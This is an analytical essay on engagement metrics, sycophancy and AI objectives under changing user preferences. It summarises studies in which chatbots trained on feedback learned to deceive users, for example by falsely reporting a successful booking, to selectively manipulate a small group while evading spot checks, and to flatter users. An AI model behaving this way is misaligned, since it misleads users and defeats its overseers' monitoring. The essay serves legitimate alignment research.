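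Chatbot developers use more varied signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. One source is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This feedback is free to the developer, unlike the judgments of paid raters, and comes from the people the product is meant to please.

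A company that uses engagement and approval to measure welfare makes the same assumptions as revealed preference: that people's choices show what they prefer, and that getting what they prefer benefits them. But a user may click on a post because the headline misled them, or want to see it when they would be better off asleep. They may also give a reply a thumbs-up for its friendly tone before they have tried the advice.

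Satisfaction surveys, like clicks, are an imperfect measure of welfare. Sgarro and Ramachandran note that someone who is agreeable or used to a poor service may report the same satisfaction as someone who is served well. Companies also ask for feedback so often that people have little reason to think about their answers.

### An impulsive system and a reflective one

A company that cared only about its users' welfare could still make them worse off by maximizing engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it. Some guests may love the chips, but others may wish the host would take the bowl away.

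In their model, two systems share control of a user. Suppose she is watching short videos. If a video appeals to her impulsive system, she goes straight on to the next one. If it does not, her reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account that she may get stuck there. Four numbers describe her situation:

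- *v* is the average value of a video to her reflective system, as long as she still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time each video takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that her reflective system still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video triggers the impulse to continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. She first watches an average of 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants, gaining v − W from each. She then watches an average of p/(1 − p) more because she cannot stop, and loses W on each. This gives:

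average videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 3 and W = 1, and suppose that p and q both start at 0.5. The company can then change its videos in either of two ways:

| Videos on offer | Average number watched | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.5, q = 0.5) | 3 | 3 |
| Harder to stop watching (p = 0.75, q = 0.5) | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0.5, q = 0.75) | 5 | 7 |

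Both changes raise use from three videos to five, and the average length of her visits is the same under each. But one change cuts her welfare by two-thirds, while the other more than doubles it.

If the company keeps making the original videos harder to stop, her viewing peaks at p = 0.8, when she watches six per visit and gets no net benefit. Beyond that point she stops opening the app. A company that tracked only her viewing would see it climb steadily and then fall to zero.

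Moreishness is not always bad. Suppose livelier videos are both harder to stop watching and more valuable, so that v = 3 + 2p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases her viewing from two videos to three and her welfare from 4 to 5. Raising p further increases her viewing but lowers her welfare.

Engagement can also mislead when she has perfect self-control (p = 0). Suppose a repair channel replaces its short tutorials (v = 3, q = 0.5) with a drawn-out series (v = 1.5, q = 0.75). She now watches four videos instead of two, because it takes longer to learn what she came for, and her welfare falls from 4 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for her only if it is more moreish or if it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per video.

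A company could tell the two feeds in the table apart by asking users how worthwhile each visit was. By the paper's formulas, a ten-video visit is worth an average of −1.5 to the user if the videos are hard to stop and +14.5 if they stay interesting for longer. Even a small survey could detect a difference that large if people answered reflectively.

The model treats the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones, a disputed choice that economists also make when they favor plans over behavior in the moment. It also holds those preferences fixed. Suppose the original feed made everything else she does duller, cutting W from 1 to 0.5. Her welfare in the model would rise from 3 to 4.5, because the formula measures the gain from a visit relative to her alternatives. She would also tolerate 12 videos per visit, instead of six, before she quit.

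### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated preferences differ on a real platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

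Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the tweets in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the algorithm's choices also made users feel worse about their political opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so extra time does not show that users prefer everything the algorithm promotes.

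Engagement may still be a useful signal, since ranking by it did a little better than no ranking at all. The study also covers only one moment. Over the years, the algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, so even the chronological tweets are not necessarily what users would have seen without it.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new ranking was less angry and partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may reasonably want such a feed, but it would not necessarily leave them better informed. With more than 20 tweets to choose from, a platform might find civil posts by opponents that readers would welcome.

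Some kinds of engagement reflect what people care about better than others. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. On average, people's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm tended to promote.

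Likes and reposts fitted users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely correlated with those values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). One explanation is that people reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this causally, and their engagement data cover only 149 people. Posts that conflict with someone's values also don't always make her worse off, because a person who values kindness may still want to know what unkind politicians are doing. But if the aim is to show people what they want, it is hard to justify giving an angry reply many times the weight of a like.

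### Approval as a training signal

OpenAI discovered the limits of user ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

By OpenAI's account, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and the recency of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive results from users.

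Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because this was not a controlled experiment. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognize the problem within days. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Experiments with simulated users suggest that training on approval can have worse effects than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained chatbots on ratings from language models playing the part of users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive to get good ratings. In one scenario, a chatbot failed to book a ticket, but the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to report a successful booking because users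 gave worse ratings when it admitted the failure.

That rating rests on a false belief, so a company could correct it by asking the user again after the travel date. Other cases are harder to detect. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so average ratings and spot checks would probably miss the problem. Additional safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiments do not show how many real people would reward manipulation, though the 2% result suggests that a small share could be enough for a chatbot to learn it.

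People tend to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those with the flattering chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. As Cheng and colleagues point out, both the ratings and the repeat visits would encourage a developer to train for more flattery. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who never gets an apology and has no way to rate the chatbot.

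Their comparison leaves open whether people want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already provide. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using four versions of one OpenAI model. The first had instructions to put accuracy above agreement, the second had no special instructions, and the third and fourth had instructions to be moderately and extremely agreeable, respectively. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer on a set of factual questions, the four versions' final answers were correct 82%, 60%, 45% and 9% of the time.

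Each of two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the most accurate version 0.78 points lower for respect than the ordinary one and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. But these approval ratings did not differ significantly among the ordinary version and the two agreeable ones, even though one of these three gave way under pressure 40% of the time and another nearly always did.

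One weakness of that contrast is that participants never saw the factual test, so they could not have rated the assistants on it. The instructions also changed the assistants' tone as well as how much they agreed with users, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its independence. But warmth and accuracy may be hard to separate in practice. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares each model's answers to the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt, which separates deference to the user from ordinary error.

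Approval does discourage the most blatant flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated an assistant as more trustworthy and competent as its replies went from critical to moderately affirming, but less so when the praise became excessive. Similarly, in the trials of relationship-seeking chatbots, the most popular version was moderately warm. A developer who trains on ratings may therefore produce a chatbot that agrees with people as much as it can without their noticing.

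Preferring such a chatbot can be reasonable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and some of them may have wanted company more than advice. Their choice becomes misleading when a developer treats it as evidence that the advice was good.

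### Predictions that make themselves true

Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that these problems stem from how researchers justify recommender systems. Researchers usually say that a recommender estimates people's preferences and uses those estimates to find items that are good for them. This is a claim about welfare, but they find that most of the research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They think it relies on economic theories that behavioral scientists and philosophers have since undermined, and they call for work across these fields to replace those theories.

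A recommender can help bring about the behavior it predicts. Suppose a listener likes jazz and soul equally and plays half of whatever a music service suggests. The service mistakenly predicts that she prefers jazz, so it suggests nine jazz tracks for every soul track. Jazz then makes up 90% of what she plays, and the prediction looks accurate.

The service could discover this mistake by comparing how often she accepts each kind of suggestion, which is 50% for both. It could also suggest some tracks at random, as Netflix does. But suppose that after a year of mostly jazz she likes it more, and now accepts 70% of the jazz tracks and 50% of the soul. The service's originally false prediction has become true. A random test would confirm that she prefers jazz, although a year of soul might have given her the opposite preference and made her just as happy.

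Accurate predictions are weak evidence that a recommender has served someone well. An engineer can improve accuracy by learning more about people or by making them more predictable. Either change raises the score on the usual test, which is whether the system correctly predicts the next click.

### The case for behavioral data

Companies still have good reasons to use behavioral data. Clicking is a choice that takes at least a little time, whereas people lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately. Behavioral data also cover every user, while surveys produce too little data to rank millions of posts for each person. Kleinberg and colleagues would use surveys mainly to find out where engagement is a reliable guide to welfare.

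What people say they want can also be unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and they did so more often when the choice was difficult.

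Some participants appeared to adopt a simpler rule as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer should ignore changes that come from tiredness but may want to respect those that come from reflection. Repeating questions within a session helps distinguish them, because a person's principles are unlikely to change in a few minutes. If her answers differ as much within a session as between sessions, the differences are probably noise. If they differ much more between sessions, her views may have changed, and the developer has to decide whether to follow the earlier or later ones. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should be aligned with the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, but don't answer the question.

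People are less used to making choices about kidneys than about videos, so their ratings of everyday products may be more stable. Random noise is also often less harmful than a consistent bias, because noise averages out over many answers. A thousand hurried ratings can still give a good estimate of which of two replies people prefer. But if most clicks came from a misleading headline, researchers could not tell that from the clicks alone, even with a million of them.

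The best behavioral evidence is probably whether people come back. A misleading headline wins a click today but may cost the platform a user next month. Suppose that honest headlines keep people on a site for 100 minutes a week, and 1% of users leave for good each week. Clickbait raises the time to 130 minutes but doubles the share who leave to 2%. If these rates stay the same, the average user's total time on the site is:

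honest headlines: 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 minutes

clickbait: 130 / 0.02 = 6,500 minutes

A company will choose clickbait if it looks at weekly use, but not if it looks further ahead. Return visits are also more likely than extra minutes to reflect a considered decision. In the two-system model, only the reflective system decides whether to open the app.

But that decision shows only whether a visit is better than no visit. In the model, the feed that maximizes use (p = 0.8) keeps its user coming back while giving her no net benefit. People may also return out of habit, or because their friends are there, like the students who stayed on TikTok while wishing it did not exist.

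Retention works best as a measure when users hold false beliefs that they eventually discover, such as believing a misleading headline or thinking a booking was made when it wasn't. It doesn't help when a service changes people's tastes, because someone who has come to love the feed, or lost interest in everything else, will keep returning. Such changes take time, so a company that measures success over a year has more to gain from them than one that measures it over a day.

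## Objectives that take preference change into account

Training a system to keep users satisfied for a year rewards it for anything that keeps them satisfied, including changing what they want. Better data would not solve this problem, because the developer would still have to decide whether the system should serve the preferences users have now or those they will have after using it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this decision mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and compared eight objectives. They found that each objective either can lead a system to change people in ways they may not want or makes it so cautious that it may do very little.

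### When the reward function can change

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A reward function gives each step a number, and standard methods assume that this function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues made it depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

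current situation, current θ and action → chances of each new situation and new θ

The same step can then have one value under her θ today and another under her θ next month. The developer has to choose an objective that determines which value counts.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Under his original preferences, each showing is worth −100. But one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each showing at +100 until the system stops and he returns to his original preferences. Suppose doing nothing is worth zero to him under either set of preferences, and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times.

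| Preferences used as the standard | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| His original ones | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| His altered ones | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system rewarded in real time, according to Bob's opinion at each step, gets 100 for showing him conspiracy theories and nothing for leaving him alone. It therefore shows him the theories and changes his preferences, although the result is a loss of 300 by the preferences he started with. The total of 100 mixes two standards, as did the $150 gain for the woman whose use of a free service grew from ten hours to twenty.

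Bob's beliefs probably changed more than his tastes did. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs, tastes, moods and even hunger in θ because current methods for learning reward functions from human feedback do not separate them. They accept that a change in belief should generally not count as a change in reward, and suggest that a developer could value each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. If Bob would object to conspiracy theories whenever he knew they were false, this approach would settle his case.

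But the same numbers could describe a man who hates his first exercise class, loves the later ones, and never believes anything false. Many people would welcome the influence in his case and condemn it in Bob's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a problem's mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right objective.

### Incentives to influence people

An analyst can't say that a system has influenced someone without knowing what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the policy of always doing nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes her θ likely to follow a different course than it would under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences her.

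The word "every" matters because influencing Bob may be only one of several ways to get the maximum reward. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns a real-time reward of −100 + 100 = 0, the same as doing nothing. A system can therefore get the maximum reward while leaving him alone, and the objective creates no influence incentive. Over three steps, the system can get the maximum of 100 only by changing him, so the objective does create one.

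The definition does not imply that the influence is harmful. A good language course might make students fonder of reading in French, and an objective that rewarded their enjoyment could create an incentive to do this. The definition also depends on what counts as inaction. For a news feed, inaction could mean an empty page, a chronological list of posts, or no app at all, and a user's preferences might develop differently under each.

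Influencing a user's preferences often lowers reward at first, so whether a system gains from it can depend on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a user values a feed at 5 a day by her present tastes and would value it at 6 a day if it changed them, but she would lose 30 in enjoyment during the change. Only a system that plans more than 30 days ahead would gain from changing her tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for two sets of preferences, where the user cannot return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive for any system that plans far enough ahead.

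Planning only a day ahead would remove this incentive but would favor clickbait, whose downsides appear later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Developers therefore cannot prevent unwanted influence just by choosing a short or a long horizon.

### Eight objectives

The next table lists the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues devised the fifth and eighth and based the others on approaches that researchers already use or have proposed.

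| Objective | What the system maximizes | Whose preferences judge | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Total value, with a new standard at each step | The person's at that step | Shifts people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Total value of all steps by one standard | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any change she ends up approving of can count as a success |
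| Initial reward | Total value of all steps by one standard | The person's at the start | Keeps her from changing her mind, or moves her into a life she comes to dislike |
| Natural-shifts reward | Total value, with a new standard at each step | Those she would probably have had by then without the system | Gives no credit for helping her to develop better preferences, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her preferences on their natural course | The person's at each step | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
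| Myopic reward | Value of the next step alone | The person's at that step | Allows quick forms of influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Total value of all steps by one standard | A set that the developer considers correct | Requires the developer to know which set is correct, and can still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD (unanimous approval) | A policy at least as good as inaction by every standard, with no such alternative that is better by one and worse by none | All those that the system could lead her to have | May allow only inaction |

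Several of these objectives match standards that economists use. Initial reward uses the old preferences, and final reward uses the new ones. Unanimous approval and the cautious rule for changes in taste both require the old and new preferences to agree. Real-time reward resembles measuring a user's surplus each year by that year's tastes and adding up the results.

Natural-shifts reward accounts for the fact that people also change on their own, which the choice between old and new preferences leaves out. A service that a girl joins at 12 should probably not serve the tastes she had at 12 when she is 18, but the service may have partly shaped her tastes at 18. This objective would use the tastes she would have had at 18 without the service, which nobody can observe.

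Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these objectives without intending to. Training a recommender to maximize clicks over time comes close to maximizing real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings of finished replies is closer to maximizing final reward, since a reply can influence the rater before she rates it. This would help explain why chatbots trained this way can flatter users.

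Another of their examples shows how maximizing final reward can look like success. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developer trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing people's worries about their health worked better than repeatedly encouraging them to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes Alice's worries, and she ends up eating badly but content. She now approves of what it did, although she would have been horrified by it when she made the request.

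### Lock-in and the would-be poet

Initial reward gives a system no incentive to create new preferences, because its objective ignores them, but it does give an incentive to preserve old ones. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system does best by keeping him that way. If he lost interest, it would influence him to regain it. Asking him again every few months might not help, because by then he would say that he wanted more of the same.

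A therapy chatbot could cause a similar problem. Suppose a developer learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then trains the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many conversations. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this kind of lock-in for people whose assistants keep a changing record of their values. In a simplified version with one person and no influence from friends, each period works as follows:

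change in her values = w × (values that suit current conditions − her values) + α × (assistant's record − her values)

change in the assistant's record = λ × (her values − assistant's record)

Here w is how quickly she adapts to her surroundings, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her toward its record, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates that record. If conditions shift steadily by v per period, she eventually stays a fixed distance behind them:

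gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Suppose conditions shift by 1 point a month and she closes 20% of the gap each month. Without an assistant, she stays 5 points behind. With an assistant that has α and λ both at 0.1, she stays 10 points behind. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces this to 6 points. In this model, an assistant that updates its record faster adds less to her lag.

In the model, the best values are those that suit current conditions, but this is not always true. A person who still cares about privacy when everyone around her has stopped may have good reason to. The model nevertheless shows a problem with judging an assistant by how much people use it. People in the model are more likely to use assistants that match their current values, so use stays high even when both the assistants and the values have fallen far behind current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

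Serving a person's initial preferences can also move her away from them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, but he never pursues it. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would then come to dislike the life and value each period of it at −10.

Suppose each period Derek spends as a poet is worth +10 by his initial preferences and −10 by the preferences he has from the second period on, while his ordinary life is worth zero by both. If the assistant keeps him writing poetry for ten periods, it scores 100 by his initial preferences. But if each period is valued by the preferences he has at the time, the first contributes +10 and the other nine contribute −10 each, for a total of −80.

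Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition. Correcting his beliefs would not help either, since he already accepts that poetry may make him unhappy.

### Unanimous approval

ParetoUD never lets a system do something that is worse than inaction by any preferences it could lead the person to have. The other seven objectives can all recommend policies that break this rule. In an invented version of Bob's case, the system has more to choose from:

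| What the system shows Bob | Value by his original preferences | Value by his altered preferences | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 | No |
| Local news | +5 | +3 | Yes |
| Local news with useful maps | +6 | +4 | Yes |
| Science documentaries | +40 | −1 | No |

The system would choose local news with maps, which is better than plain local news by both standards. It would reject the documentaries, although one version of Bob would gain a great deal from them and the other would hardly mind.

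When two sets of preferences disagree, economists can leave the options unranked, but a system still has to choose one. Under ParetoUD, the system does nothing. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also keep the man who dreads exercise classes from attending one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes ParetoUD's test, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

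Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes the test, so ParetoUD would probably recommend it in many real situations. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that follows ParetoUD must take a better option when one passes. The stronger reason to expect inaction is that any other action must be acceptable under many different sets of preferences. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being acceptable under each set, independently of the others. The chance that it is acceptable under all of them is 35% with ten sets (0.9¹⁰) and about 0.5% with fifty (0.9⁵⁰). Real preferences overlap, so the true chances would be higher, but a user of a general-purpose chatbot could probably develop far more than fifty sets.

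Even preferences the person will never have can block an action under this rule. If a system could make her hate music, the rule would not let it recommend any, even if it was not going to change her tastes. A system with more ways to influence people can therefore do less for them.

### A recommender that sometimes stays silent

Recommending nothing can also be useful, since a poor suggestion may be worse than none. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) designed a recommender for leisure trips that makes no suggestion when none is expected to help. A trip takes time and money that the traveler cannot get back if she dislikes the place. Most recommenders rank places by popularity, ratings and past behavior, and account for distance only roughly, if at all.

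They propose two tests. The first lets the recommender suggest a place only if the trip is likely enough to be worth its cost. With normally distributed errors, the calculation is:

chance of a worthwhile trip = Φ[(estimated benefit − estimated cost) / uncertainty]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the recommender estimates that a restaurant is worth $12 to a woman and costs $10 to reach, with an uncertainty of $4. The chance that she benefits is Φ(0.5), or about 69%, so the suggestion passes if the required chance is 60% but not if it is 75%.

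The second test limits her expected regret, which is how much better off she would be with the best alternative. If a nearby café would give her a net benefit of $5 and the restaurant would give her $2, her regret from choosing the restaurant would be $3. The recommender would suggest the restaurant only if the limit were $3 or more.

Uğurel and Yabe tried both tests in a simulated city with 250 travelers. They trained the recommenders on 59 days of trips and averaged the sixtieth day's results over five runs, measuring the benefit on a scale with no natural unit.

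| Recommender | Average net benefit per trip | Trips not worth their cost | Suggestions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% |
| Chance of benefit at least 60% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% |
| Limited expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% |

The regret test closed about half of the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of travelers' tastes. It also reduced the share of travelers who did worse than they would have on their own from 39.7% to 31.3%. Requiring a 90% chance of benefit removed these gains because it made the recommender so cautious that it withheld every suggestion.

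These results come from synthetic travelers, so they do not show how much real people would gain. The tests account for uncertainty about a traveler's tastes and costs, but appear to assume that those tastes stay fixed. If a year of suggestions made her fond of distant restaurants, her feedback would make the recommender more confident that such restaurants benefit her. To protect her, a developer could run the tests under both her old and new tastes, but the recommender would then abstain more often, as it would under ParetoUD.

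### A penalty on preference shifts

A developer could instead penalize influence on preferences without prohibiting it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130°. Users adapted their preferences to what they expected to see, as in the model of chosen worldviews by Bernheim and colleagues. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences there.

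A recommender that planned ahead did exactly this, moving users from where they started into one small region. A short-sighted recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. The researchers then trained new versions on a broader objective:

score = value by the user's current preferences + value by her initial preferences + value by the preferences she would have had with random recommendations

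The last term is a proxy for how people would change without a recommender. The two added terms penalize the system for moving users toward content they would otherwise have disliked. The table gives the results for the recommenders that planned ahead.

| Standard | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that the recommender itself produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
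| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The first row shows how each recommender scores by the preferences its own users ended up with. The penalty lowers this score by almost a third, so a company that tracked only current engagement would reject the penalty. By users' initial preferences, however, the unpenalized recommender scored slightly below zero, while the penalized one scored 6.21.

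The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the new preferences get. If an analyst takes a weighted average of the first two rows, similar to Pettigrew's proposal, the unpenalized recommender wins only if the new preferences get more than 74% of the weight (6.29 / 8.50). Like his proposal, this average assumes that different preferences can be measured on a common scale.

The researchers trained the penalized recommender to maximize this sum, so the large gain in it is not independent evidence that the penalty helps people. They also chose a setting in which a recommender could score higher by changing preferences. The experiment shows that a developer can train a system to avoid such changes, but not how often real recommenders cause them.

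A real company would also have to estimate users' preferences from what they saw and clicked. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this and used it to train and evaluate new recommenders. The model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalized recommender, about twice the true figure of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized recommender was close, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but a company could easily underestimate the harm from an unpenalized recommender.

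The penalty discourages good changes along with bad ones. A music service that helped a listener appreciate jazz would lose points whether it was judged by her initial preferences or by the preferences she would have had if it had played random songs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty will lower the scores of some harmless recommenders.

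### Separate limits on different kinds of influence

Kanwal and Tran would accept that AI systems change people and set limits on how they do it. A system would maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* The system must not cause too much conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end of the period, she must not regret too much of what happened.
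- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences must stay close enough to the course they would have taken under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The factual errors behind her preferences must not grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

An advantage of this proposal is that it models beliefs separately from preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob violates epistemic integrity, so the developer does not need to decide which version of Bob to serve. The listener who comes to like jazz has no false beliefs, so only the other limits apply to her.

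Several of the constraints would be weak on their own. Reflective endorsement has the same fault as final reward, because Bob's altered self endorses what happened to him. A system could also create inner coherence by lowering someone's ambitions. An amateur pianist who feels guilty about spending her evenings scrolling a feed would have less inner conflict if she stopped caring about the piano.

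Bounded influence would limit such changes, whether good or bad. Kanwal and Tran cap both how far preferences can be from the baseline at any one time and the sum of these distances over the period. Suppose a developer measures preferences by how many minutes a day a user wants to spend on a feed, and caps the distance at 10 minutes and the sum of the monthly distances at 60 over a year. The feed could then raise her desired use by 5 minutes for the whole year, or by 10 minutes for six months if the effect then disappeared. They describe the first cap as a limit on speed, but in their formula it limits only distance, so the feed could cause the full 10-minute change on the first day.

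Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the limits, the baseline and the method of measuring preferences, and say that each involves a value judgment. They note that a baseline of no intervention suits people who need protection from manipulation, but not those whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. A system that stays close to what an addicted gambler would otherwise want does not help him. Their framework requires developers to state these judgments but gives little guidance on how to make them.

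### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences can be the right target for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that an assistant can account for preference changes caused by learning if it aims for what a person would want with better information, but in their view this doesn't deal with real changes in values. They would instead align an AI system with norms that suit its role, much as people expect a doctor or a librarian to follow professional standards as well as please the people they serve.

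One proposal for a general-purpose assistant is to start from what makes a good human assistant. Such an assistant does not assume she knows exactly what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, she helps the person understand it and does not pretend to know which option is best. She lets the person's values change through exploration and reflection, but does not manipulate them. She also respects other people, and may refuse to help someone who wants to hurt them.

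Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train on norms to some extent, even when they call it training on preferences. Raters often judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. Their answers are evidence about how assistants should behave, so a developer could ask them directly what kinds of influence are acceptable. For example, raters could judge whether a reply gave a user reasons she could check or took advantage of her loneliness.

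Norms can rule out a method of influence without determining which preferences a person should end up with. An assistant could tell Derek what poets' lives are like and help him write if he decided to, without pushing him into poetry or talking him out of it. This approach resembles the earlier test of whether people accept a method of influence.

People still have to agree on the norms, and they may disagree about where encouragement ends and manipulation begins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards, with different standards for different systems. Those standards could change too, partly under the influence of AI. If people become used to chatbots that beg them not to leave, they may stop regarding this as manipulation.

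Norms are also too general for many everyday decisions. A rule against exploiting tired listeners may stop a music service from starting another track at midnight, but it does not help the service choose between two albums in the afternoon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward learned from preferences can work for narrow tasks like this, where people know how to weigh one consideration against another. A service could therefore rank albums by what its listeners prefer, while following norms about how it may influence those preferences.
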